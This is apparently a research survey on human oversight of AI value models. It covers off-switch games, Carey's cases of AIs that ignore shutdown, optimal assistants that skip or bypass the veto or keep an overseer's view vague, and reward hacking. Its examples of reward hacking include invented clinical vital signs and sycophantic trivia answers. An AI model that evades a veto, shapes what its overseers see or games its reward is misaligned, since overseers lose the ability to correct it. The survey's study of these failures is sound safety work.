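# Errors in an AI's Model of Human Values That Overseers Never Get to Judge

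## The human overseer as a check on an AI's model of human values

Under human oversight, people can approve, veto or correct what an AI system proposes to do. One argument for oversight is that designers can build the system's value model (the part, explicit or learned, that estimates how good an outcome or action is for people) wrongly and fail to find the fault by inspecting it. An overseer, the person who holds the veto, perhaps with tools to help, may still notice that one of the AI's conclusions is wrong. A conclusion here is any judgement the AI reaches with its value model, such as "this plan is best", whether or not anyone sees it. The AI therefore has a reason to defer, which means letting the overseer's veto or correction decide even when it conflicts with the AI's own estimate.

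Suppose an AI runs a nursing home's daily operations, and its value model measures residents' distress by how often they press the call button. The AI works out that removing the buttons would reduce calls to zero, and it ranks this plan far above every other. A nurse who read the plan would reject it at once.

The manager might never get to judge an error in the value model, for at least two reasons. First, the model might agree with the staff on ordinary days and favour disconnecting the call buttons only when a heat wave, a power cut and a staff shortage coincide, which happens in about one in a million decisions. The staff reviewed several thousand decisions before they came to rely on the system, and none involved that combination. Second, the plan might reach the manager as a year of changes to rotas, suppliers and maintenance contracts. She reads all of it and approves it because each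 change looks sensible by itself, but together the changes leave the call system broken and nobody responsible for repairing it.

This value model has a structural error, which is a fault in the model's form or assumptions that more data within the model does not correct. A million more records of button presses would improve the AI's estimate of how often residents press the button, but would not correct its assumption that a resident who does not press it is content. The manager's plan is illegible, meaning that the overseer cannot work out what it would lead to, even with the plan in front of her. The night of the heat wave is rare in use, meaning that such nights seldom occur after deployment. It may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike the cases on which the designers trained or tested the value model. Rare cases are not always off-distribution, since the designers might have simulated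 a thousand power cuts. Off-distribution cases can also be common, as they would be if a change in the law made every decision off-distribution from the next morning.

### What an AI gains by waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of why an AI would accept a veto. It analyses a game between a human and an AI that wants what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. The AI has a plan and moves first. It can act on the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the AI off.

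Write U for the plan's true value to the human, and count being off as 0. The AI has only a probability distribution over U. The human, in the simplest version, allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Acting at once is then worth the average, E[U], and switching off is worth 0, so without the human the AI can secure the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). Waiting yields U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative, which averages out at E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is the difference:

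E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Take a plan that the AI believes is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1.

| True value of the plan | Probability | Act | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.9 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| −50 | 0.1 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The gain is 9 − 4 = 5, which equals the expected harm that the veto averts (a loss of 50, one time in ten). It can never be negative, because replacing losses with zeros cannot lower an average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result in a slightly different form. The gain is the smaller of two quantities, the expected benefit of the plan in the cases where it is good (here 9) and the expected harm in the cases where it is bad (here 5). It is strictly positive whenever the AI gives some probability to both, even if the AI is fairly sure of its plan, but it shrinks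 as confidence grows. If the probability of the bad case falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the gain drops from 5 to 0.5.

Waiting for the overseer can help only if the veto depends on U. If the off switch tripped at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. Real overseers fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a random one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake and who lets a plan proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier judge. With β = 10, the overseer in the example passes the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one less than 1% of the time, and the gain from waiting falls to about 2.5. With β = 50, the gain is about −0.4, so the AI would do better to go ahead without asking. Their example of a very noisy overseer is an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool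 in a driverless car, which would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

Later papers examine other assumptions of the game. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that an AI might not value learning in the way the proof requires, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) lets the human and the AI hold different information.

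### When the AI has nothing left to learn

In the game, the human's decision is the only source of evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the AI had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

The worked example shows why. Suppose the AI can find out which case it is in by studying the residents or reading old records. Nine times in ten it learns that the plan is worth +10 and carries it out, and the other time it learns that the plan is worth −50 and drops it. The average is 9, the same as with a perfect judge, but without a veto. Once the AI knows U, the formula gives zero in either case: 10 − 10 in the good one and 0 − 0 in the bad one. An AI that foresees this has little reason to preserve the veto even while it is still uncertain, if being switched off would keep it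 from learning U.

The problem of fully updated deference is an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, to the research programme of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an AI that has somehow concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. The AI starts making blue ones, and when the humans reach for the off switch, it infers that blue was wrong. It then finds out that their favourite colour is red and makes red paperclips. It prefers this to letting them switch it off, even though whatever people do with the universe will probably involve a good deal of their favourite colour.

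Nothing goes wrong in such a story if the value model is sound, because an AI that correctly learns what people want will drop bad plans unprompted. The harm comes from the AI's belief that people want paperclips, which no answer about their colour can correct. In the exchange the post relays, Russell objects that an AI could reach this state only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero at the start. He adds that if the AI's final model is slightly off and people get 99.9% of the possible value, this is probably still far better than they would manage by themselves. He also disputes that the AI can always "keep observing" without any downside. Observing is an action like any other, he argues, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has the usual reason to let people veto it.

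Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops looking for evidence well before it is certain, once it expects that more evidence would not be worth gathering. He expects the AI's average estimate at that point to be far from human values under any learning rule that people now know how to write down. The post's author does not take a side but sees the main question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that cannot be corrected. That seems right, and it makes Russell's 99.9% less reassuring than it sounds, because the figure describes what people receive once the AI has pursued its model as far as it can. Matching human judgement on nearly all the cases anyone has checked does not guarantee that result.

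### The same zero, computed wrongly

Suppose the odds given earlier for the plan worth +10 or −50 are correct, but the AI's value model has a structural error that leaves it unable to represent the bad outcome. The nursing-home model has this kind of error because it has no term for a resident who suffers in silence. The AI therefore assigns +10 a probability of one. It calculates that acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it puts the gain from deferring at zero, when the true gain is still 5.

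An AI with a correct model of human values also computes zero benefit from waiting for the overseer's judgment, so the zero alone doesn't show whether an AI's model is correct. Nor does it guarantee that the AI will be indifferent between waiting and acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for an AI certain of its objective only if the human is perfectly rational. If the AI is certain that a plan is worth 10 but sees a 1% chance that the overseer will veto it by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.9, so the AI acts without waiting.

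Repeated vetoes can correct a bad guess but not a structural error. Suppose an AI gives the bad case a probability of one in a thousand and believes that overseers judge correctly 99% of the time. One veto raises that probability to about 9%. A second veto, from another person judging independently, raises it to about 91%, and the AI drops the plan. But if the AI starts at zero, no veto can change its mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the weight of the evidence, and the result is always zero. Even after a hundred vetoes, the AI can only conclude that the overseers were wrong every time.

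A designer might respond by making the AI less certain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and that artificially adding uncertainty loses more value when the AI has more options. The added uncertainty can also be about the wrong thing. For example, an AI may be very unsure which colour of paperclip people want without doubting that they want paperclips.

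### Proofs and simulations with wrong models

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study how wrong models affect an AI that learns from orders. In every round, a human gives a robot an order. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human values, then takes the action that is best on that estimate, whether or not she ordered it. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to infer the weights, which the human knows. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and it does better if the human sometimes errs.

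The case for disobedience weakens when the model is wrong, but how much depends on the error. One possible error is misestimating how reliable the human is. Milli and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to a robot that adopts the weights under which the observed orders are most likely, because the error scales all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It can, however, change the behaviour of the robot that would be optimal under a correct model, because that robot also starts from prior beliefs about the weights, and the assumed reliability determines how far an order can outweigh them.

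An AI's model of human values has a structural error if it leaves out a feature that the human cares about. The main evidence on the effects of such errors comes from simulations with ten actions and, in the standard set-up, ten features. Robots that lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than they would have with the right model, and could end up doing worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with unnecessary extra features obeyed more, and in time they still gained as much as possible from their autonomy. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

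The paper proves part of this, namely that a robot of this kind can never carry out an order that no setting of its weights would make the best choice. Suppose it sees two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. No weights put the middle action ahead of both others. The human may have an excellent reason for ordering the middle action, such as a third feature that the designers left out, but the robot will refuse however often she repeats the order.

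One proposed test for missing features has the robot obey every order during a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in simulation. After each order, the robot checks whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have picked the same action. If the model disagrees with the orders too often, it probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this recovered much of the loss caused by missing features and caused no loss when no feature was missing.

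Carey (2017) challenges the guarantee more directly in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework in which an AI pursues a human's objective that only the human knows. Carey constructs small games in which an AI's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a programmer's mistake. In one game, the AI chooses between a modest action worth 1 and an ambitious one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The ambitious action is worth either 2 or −50. The mistake is a flipped sign, so a faulty AI uses the formula 2 + 52θ instead. It values the ambitious action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the human orders and whatever it has learned about θ.

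In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ equals 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. No outcome in the game gives her more than 2, so even perfect results in the other 95% would add only 1.9, and she loses on average whatever strategy she adopts. Adding an off switch that the AI can obey or ignore doesn't change this, because the faulty AI calculates that it should ignore the switch.

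A shutdown command does help if the AI obeys it by hard-coded rule, without consulting its reward function. The human can then order the modest action and, if the AI does something else, order it to shut down. She gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can take a route on which the command does not apply, it takes that route and the losses return. Rewarding the AI for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working correctly. Compensating it for exactly the reward it gives up by shutting down works if the detour would slightly lower its reward, but fails if the detour would slightly raise it.

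Carey stipulates the 10% figure and does not estimate how often real systems would contain such faults. His games are still decisive as counterexamples. The earlier theorems assume that the AI correctly infers what the human values, but an AI with the wrong reward function does not, and more evidence does not correct its errors. Carey argues that a mistaken prior or a problematic discount rate can cause the same problem.

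### People as critics from outside the model

These results weaken one reason for an AI to defer to people, which is that its own value model assigns some probability to being wrong. They strengthen another, which is that people can judge correctly even when the value model cannot represent the right answer. The nurse who rejects the call-button plan relies on knowing what it is like for a frail person to be unable to call anyone, rather than on the count of button presses. People are therefore useful as critics of the value model as well as a source of data for it.

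Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that when an AI calculates that an action is excellent, it should treat that result as possibly the product of a design error that people outside can see and it cannot. The error may even be in the formula by which it learns from people. According to the entry, the AI must not treat this doubt as one more uncertainty to average over, because it would then extract from its overseers whatever its formula counts as information and go ahead with the action that comes out best. The entry considers it an unsolved problem how to state the required kind of doubt mathematically.

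In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no corrective value in being overridden, will see a human veto only as a risk to that goal. Even a benevolent agent then has an incentive to make the veto less likely. Clark adds that this incentive weakens if the agent expects oversight of itself to be worth keeping, and concedes that it is contested whether actual systems treat their goals as settled.

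A serious objection to the outside-critic argument is that designers who built the value model badly may also have built badly the part that takes in criticism. Carey gives an example in which the trial-period test fails. An AI's model of the world treats two actions, one better and one worse, as a single action, and whenever the AI decides to perform it, the worse one results. During the trial, the human chooses the better action every time. The AI records that she performed "the action", as it predicted, and passes with a perfect score. After the trial, it always does the worse thing. If the better action is shutting down, the human's orders to shut down never register. The nursing home could have the same problem on a smaller scale if the AI filed the nurse's objection as a staff complaint and looked for ways to reduce staff complaints.

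The reply applies most strongly to criticism that the AI must interpret. Learning from "this plan ignores people who suffer quietly" requires concepts that the AI's value model may lack, whereas obeying "stop" requires much less. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the AI's actions even if the reward function, the prior and the list of available actions all contain mistakes. The AI must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

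Even if the nurse has a switch that always works, the gain of 5 in the worked example depends on the overseer knowing about the plan before it takes effect and being able to tell a plan worth +10 from one worth −50. So the nurse must see the AI's conclusion in time to stop the plan, and she must be able to tell from that conclusion that the residents will have no way to call for help.

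## What a check is worth when the overseer sees only part

Coverage, c, is the probability that a harmful conclusion reaches an overseer. Recognition, r, is the probability that an overseer who sees a harmful conclusion realises it is harmful. The share of harmful plans she catches is q = c × r. She may also veto some good plans by mistake, and f is the share of good plans lost this way.

The plan worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1 can illustrate what such an overseer is worth. The calculation is only an illustration, and none of its numbers describes a real system. Without a check, the AI acts and averages 4. A tenth of the plans are harmful and each one caught saves 50, so the vetoes add 5q. Nine tenths are good and each one blocked forfeits 10, so mistaken vetoes cost 9f. The gain from deferring is therefore

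5q − 9f

An overseer who sees everything and never errs brings the full gain of 5. If only one harmful plan in five reaches her and she recognises half of those, q is 0.1 and the gain falls to 0.5, even if she never blocks a good plan. If she also blocks more than about 5.6% of the good plans, the check does more harm than good.

That 5.6% is a share of all good plans, including those she never reads. If she reads a random fifth of the plans, she can wrongly veto up to about 28% of the good ones she reads before the check becomes harmful. Reading only a sample reduces the harm from a poor judge and the benefit from a good one by the same proportion.

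### Why one strength cannot replace the other

Coverage and recognition multiply, so the smaller one sets a ceiling on the gain.

| Coverage | Recognition | Share caught | Gain with no false vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The last two rows correspond to the two failures in the nursing home. The heat-wave decision almost never comes up for review, so better judges would hardly help. The manager reads the year of changes in full without recognising the harm, so more paperwork would hardly help there. Raising one factor can also lower the other. If the manager reads four times as many plans but rushes, and recognition drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the share she catches falls from 10% to 8%.

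Both numbers are averages over harmful plans, so they can hide which harms get through. Suppose half the harmful plans do 10 units of harm and half do 90, so the mean is still 50. If the overseer catches one harmful plan in ten, and it is always a mild one, the gain is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

A weak check also does little to make a riskier kind of plan acceptable. If the chance of harm were 30% instead of 10%, acting would average −8, and the AI should drop the plan. Waiting for a perfect judge would average 7. With an overseer who catches only a tenth of the harmful plans, waiting would average −6.5, so the AI should still drop the plan. Submitting such plans to her would be better than dropping them only if she caught more than 53% of the harmful ones.

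### What an approval proves

If 100 of 1,000 plans are harmful, the same overseer sees 20 of the harmful ones and stops 10. The other 90 go ahead along with the 900 good plans, so the check lowers the share of harmful plans among those that go ahead from 10% to about 9.1% (90 of 990).

An approval means somewhat more if she has read the plan. If she also reads a fifth of the good plans, she approves 180 good ones and the 10 harmful ones she fails to recognise, so 5.3% of the plans she approves are harmful. The plans she never reads are as risky as before. Recording only "no objection" mixes the two groups, so the record should show which plans someone read.

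A long run without vetoes is weak evidence too. Suppose the manager wants to know if the AI is sound or has a fault that makes a tenth of its plans harmful. With a perfect judge, a faulty AI would get through a hundred independent plans without a veto about three times in 100,000. With an overseer who catches a tenth of the harmful plans, it would get through 37% of the time. A hundred plans without a veto from this overseer therefore raise the odds that the AI is sound by a factor of less than three.

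### When the AI and the overseer know different things

So far, this report has treated the overseer's chance of recognising an error as fixed. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly assumes a fixed probability that the human acts rationally in its off-switch game. But what an overseer can recognise depends on which facts she has. The AI may know things about its plan that she does not, she may know things about it that the AI does not, and she can learn something from the fact that the AI asks for approval.

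Garber et al. study this situation with the partially observable off-switch game, which keeps the moves of the original game but drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. The game starts in a randomly chosen state of the world. The human and the AI each observe part of it, and then the AI acts, switches itself off or waits for the human to decide. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. They play once, waiting does not reduce the payoff, the human is rational, and both know the payoffs and the probability of each state. Garber et al. look for the optimal pair of policies, the rules for the AI and the human that together give the highest average payoff.

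The paper's main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants to delete some files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. She knows which version it runs, but the AI does not. The AI has written code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

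| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one fails without doing much damage. If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its request, so she has to decide based on her system's version. The code is worth −1 on average on 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on average on 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

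The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human keeps the same rule, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest that any pair of policies achieves. The AI avoids the off switch even though it wants exactly what the human wants. With legacy code, her rule gets both cases wrong, because she would refuse on 1.0, where the code works, and agree on 2.0, where it fails. Leaving the decision to her would average −0.5, whereas running the code averages +1. If the AI could tell her which code it had written, it could always wait, and the average would be 2.

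Garber et al. prove that if the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows about the state, as in the original off-switch game, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. They also prove that there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits if the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's. Both results hold even when neither player knows the whole state. The second is awkward for oversight, because the AIs that people most want to be able to stop may know more than their overseers.

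### Why more information helps but can reduce waiting

Giving either player more information never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair. A player can ignore new information, or add random noise to it until it is no more informative than what they had before, so every policy the pair could use earlier is still available. The same argument applies to extra messages between the players.

The guarantee covers adding to the information the players have, not redistributing it. In one example, the state has two parts, and acting pays off only when they differ. If the human sees one part and the AI sees the other, the best average payoff is 3/4. If the human learns only whether the parts differ and the AI sees nothing, the best average payoff is 1, although nobody knows either part. An overseer can therefore benefit more from one fact that settles the decision than from seeing more of the details.

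The guarantee also requires optimal play, which may be hard to find. Garber et al. show that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also consider a human who judges only from her own observation and ignores what the AI's choice to wait reveals. In one example, giving her a more detailed view lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. With the vaguer view, she approves a mixed group of cases and the AI switches itself off in the bad ones, but the detailed view leads her to reject part of that group, including some good cases. An AI that could choose what she sees would have a reason to keep her view vague.

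Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant with the human's own goals must sometimes interfere with what she observes, even when she plays optimally. An overseer may therefore have an incomplete view even when the assistant shares her goals.

A higher payoff also does not necessarily mean that the AI waits more. In a variant of the File Deletion Game with three versions, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always waits and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the optimal AI runs one type of code without asking and waits only for the other, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes it possible to run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the AI waits less. Withholding information from the AI does not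 reliably make it wait more, either. In another example, a bug-fixing AI waits less when it can no longer distinguish "some" bugs from "many".

Limited communication between the AI and the human can have the same effect. Suppose an AI runs the medicine dispenser in the nursing home. It detects which of three drugs is loaded, and the nurse knows which of four residents is waiting. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

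| | Drug X | Drug Y | Drug Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Resident 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Resident 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Resident 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the AI cannot name the drug, its best policy is to wait every time. The nurse then allows a dose only for resident 4, and the average is 2.5. With two signal lights, the AI does best to show red for X and green for Y, and to dispense Z without asking, which raises the average to 3.25. If it waited for Z as well, it would have to use one light for two drugs, and the average would be at most 3.17. With a third light, it could name every drug and always wait, for an average of about 3.58. The AI therefore does best to defer less often with two lights than with none or three.

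Garber et al. use an abstract example to prove their version of this claim. Its third column is, in effect, −1, −1, +1 and +10. With those values, always waiting does exactly as well as acting alone on the third observation, so the example does not quite establish that the AI must wait less. The dispenser table uses slightly different values, which do establish it.

A request for approval can also be a message if both sides understand it as one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which makes the grasp worth −840 on average. With a sound bracket, it would be worth +430. The operator cannot read the sensors and estimates a 30% chance of a hazard, so her expected value for the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would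 allow it even if the robot asked. Asking would subtract 100 from the payoff and, as the robot expects, would not change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

If the robot and the operator both understood a request to mean "there is a hazard", the operator would stop the grasp and the loss would be 100. She sees the same shelf in both cases, but recognition is zero in the first and complete in the second. The example depends partly on the robot being able only to proceed or ask, whereas the AI in the game of Garber et al. could also switch itself off.

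### What carries over when the value model is wrong

All of these games assume that the AI and the human have the same goals. The AI doesn't have to know her preferences, because the game can treat them as part of the state that only she observes. But it still gives each possibility the right probability and values each outcome as she does, which isn't true of an AI whose value model has a structural error.

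Some conclusions carry over anyway. The formula 5q − 9f uses the plan's true payoffs, so it holds whatever the AI believes, as long as the AI cannot get around the veto. The counterexamples also stand, because they concern an AI with the right values. They show that such an AI may still bypass its off switch instead of waiting. Extra information cannot hurt an overseer who uses it well if the AI's behaviour stays the same, but it could hurt her if the AI changes its behaviour in response to what she can see.

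The guarantee that giving the AI information never hurts does not hold. Suppose the nursing home's AI can cancel one of ten maintenance contracts, one of which covers the call system. Cancelling that one scores +5 in the AI's value model, because the calls stop, but −50 for the residents. Cancelling any other scores −1 on both measures. While the AI cannot tell the contracts apart, cancelling one at random scores −0.4 on average in its value model, so it cancels none. Once it learns which is which, it cancels the contract for the call system.

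*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with directly opposed goals. Two rivals each choose one of two places to search for a treasure, and each can expect half of it. If only one learns where it is, she can expect three quarters and her rival a quarter. If both learn it, each can again expect half.

The two results about who should decide also can't safely be applied here. Carey's games show that an AI with a faulty value model may refuse to wait even for a human who knows everything it knows. The proof that a better-informed AI need never wait assumes that the human can contribute only facts. But the nurse's veto can be valuable even when the AI knows every fact she does, because she may judge those facts better.

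No one has proved how better communication would affect waiting when the value model is wrong. Garber et al. list shared payoffs among the assumptions future work could relax. They also warn that the payoff in their game may leave out part of what the human cares about, in which case even optimal play may be undesirable.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and claims that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. One of these utilities penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. The AI's deference then depends less on its estimate of what people value, but the designers have to specify the utilities correctly.

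## Why errors gather in cases nobody has judged

Harmful conclusions are probably more common among the decisions nobody judges, so an overseer who judges a fifth of an AI's decisions would see less than a fifth of the harm. One reason is that human feedback leaves open how the value model should score cases unlike the ones people judged. The other is that an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan tends to find cases that its model overrates.

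The nursing home shows the first cause. One possible value model measures distress by button presses alone. Another does the same while the buttons work but assigns severe distress whenever a resident has no working button. On 5,000 recorded days, all with working buttons, the two models give identical scores. More such days would not tell them apart, so the outcome depends on the learning method, which may simply favour the shorter rule. If the AI's model can represent both possibilities, this is not yet a structural error, because one judged day without working buttons would tell the two apart, but somebody has to judge such a day. Inverse reward design addresses this problem by treating a reward function as evidence only about the situations its designers had in mind.

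The second cause can turn a small gap into a large loss. For example, a value model might score 9,999 of 10,000 equally common plan types correctly and overrate the other by 10 points. Its average error would be 10/10,000, or 0.001, and a random test of 1,000 plans would miss the faulty type about nine times in ten. But if the extra 10 points give the faulty type the highest score, an AI that chooses the highest-scoring plan will pick it every time. The same model's average error in use is then 10, which is 10,000 times larger.

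A better planner with the same value model makes this mistake more often, because it compares more plans. An AI that compares 100 random plans has the faulty type on its list about 1% of the time. With 10,000 plans the figure is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%. Underrating a type of plan is less dangerous. If the model scored the type 10 points too low, the AI would avoid it and lose at most that plan's advantage over the next best one.

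### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch and work out when it can occur. They study reward models, which are value models that developers train on human judgements and then use to train a policy, the rule by which an AI chooses its actions. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

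In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives its central definition. Given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated regret L, a distribution of training cases is safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on those cases, all the policies that score best under that model have regret below L. The error is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

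The positive theorem covers training distributions that give every combination of situation and action some probability. For any L above zero, such a distribution is safe if ε is small enough. As the average error approaches zero, the reward model has to become accurate everywhere, and eventually its favourite policy must be a good one. But the required ε depends on p, the probability of the rarest case in the training data. For a single choice that the AI faces repeatedly, the paper's sufficient condition reduces to

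ε < p × L / √2

and it is tight up to a factor of √2. To apply it to the 10,000 plan types, let their true values run from 0 to 8, and let the faulty type be worth 0 but score 10. The AI then picks one of the worst plans there is, so its regret is 1. The model's average error, as a fraction of the range, is 0.000125. To guarantee regret below 0.1, it would have to be below about 0.000007, roughly 18 times smaller. With a million equally common types, the requirement would be a hundred times stricter again.

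The negative theorem fixes an average error bound ε and a regret level L in advance. The training distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and all the cases it leads to have a combined probability below ε. The proof constructs a harmful reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's cases, which it scores above everything else. Because those cases are so rare in training, the model's average error stays within ε even though it ranks the bad policy highest.

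Better training data may not solve this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no cases in common, every training distribution is unsafe. Probabilities add up to 1, so the cases of at least one of those policies must have a total probability of ε or less. If ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Each style is rare in the training data, so the reward model could wrongly give one of them a high reward with almost no increase in its average error.

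### What a penalty for straying can do

Developers rarely leave the search unrestricted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots on people's preferences, they subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference policy, usually the chatbot before this training. They typically measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new policy often produces outputs that the reference policy rarely produced.

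In the ideal case, such training multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(β × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. A larger β means a weaker penalty. In this example, the faulty plan type scores 10 and, to keep the sum short, every other type scores 0.

| β | Share of the faulty type after training |
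|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | over 99.9% |

The penalty limits the error at 0.5 but has largely failed at 1. The point where it stops working depends on how much the model overrates the faulty type and how rare that type was, and the developers don't know either quantity.

Fluri and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for penalised training than for training without a penalty. If the reward model's error is small enough, the trained policy will have lower regret than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy was not already optimal under the penalty. They also prove that RLHF can still produce high regret if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. The training answers come from the reference policy, so if a chatbot almost never gives a certain harmful answer, people get almost no examples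 of it to mark down.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the two causes in a different bound. The penalty for any given policy is the same under the learned reward and the true one, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The reward model's error on its training data remains, amplified by a factor that grows as the policy moves into regions where that data was sparse. The penalty can therefore help only by limiting that movement. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the outcome of such training from existing policies, describes a similar weakness in its own method. A rare exploit missing from the calibration data can dominate the prediction error without affecting the measure meant to show how well the prediction fits.

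### Does training find these errors in practice?

The theorems of Fluri and colleagues are about the worst case. One bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely a real training run is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

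Experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest that the mismatch also occurs in practice. In one, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored them for completeness. The scoring rules rewarded documented vital signs, so notes with plausible invented readings scored too well. At first, 1.6% of the notes contained three or more invented vital signs. At that rate, a random sample of eight notes would include none of these about 88% of the time. A stronger model labelled eight of the writer's ordinary notes, and the researchers used the labels to revise the scoring rules. When they trained the writer against the revised score, its completeness score went up, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8%. Overall quality, as judged by the stronger model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

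In the other experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had backed a wrong answer. Its error rate was 3.1%, and rose to 37.7% when the model was optimised for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. Correcting the judge on 256 of the model's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%.

Both results show that a flaw affecting a few per cent of ordinary outputs can survive a correction based on ordinary outputs and then spread. Neither shows how common such flaws are in deployed systems. No physicians reviewed the notes, and the researchers instructed the trivia judge to reward agreement, then calculated the effect of training from the formula.

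### Is the failure inevitable?

Two papers from 2026 make the stronger claim that limited checking makes such failures unavoidable. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models alignment as people and AIs exchanging messages until their estimates of each objective nearly match. His analysis of agents with limited computing power assumes that they learn only by drawing random samples and evaluating states. He proves that for any protocol of a certain type, there is a task on which two participants' prior beliefs differ by at least a small amount ν and which takes on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. He then constructs a case in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of possible states. With 20 states, 1/ν would be about e^20, or 485 million. He concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what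 people wanted, is "globally inevitable".

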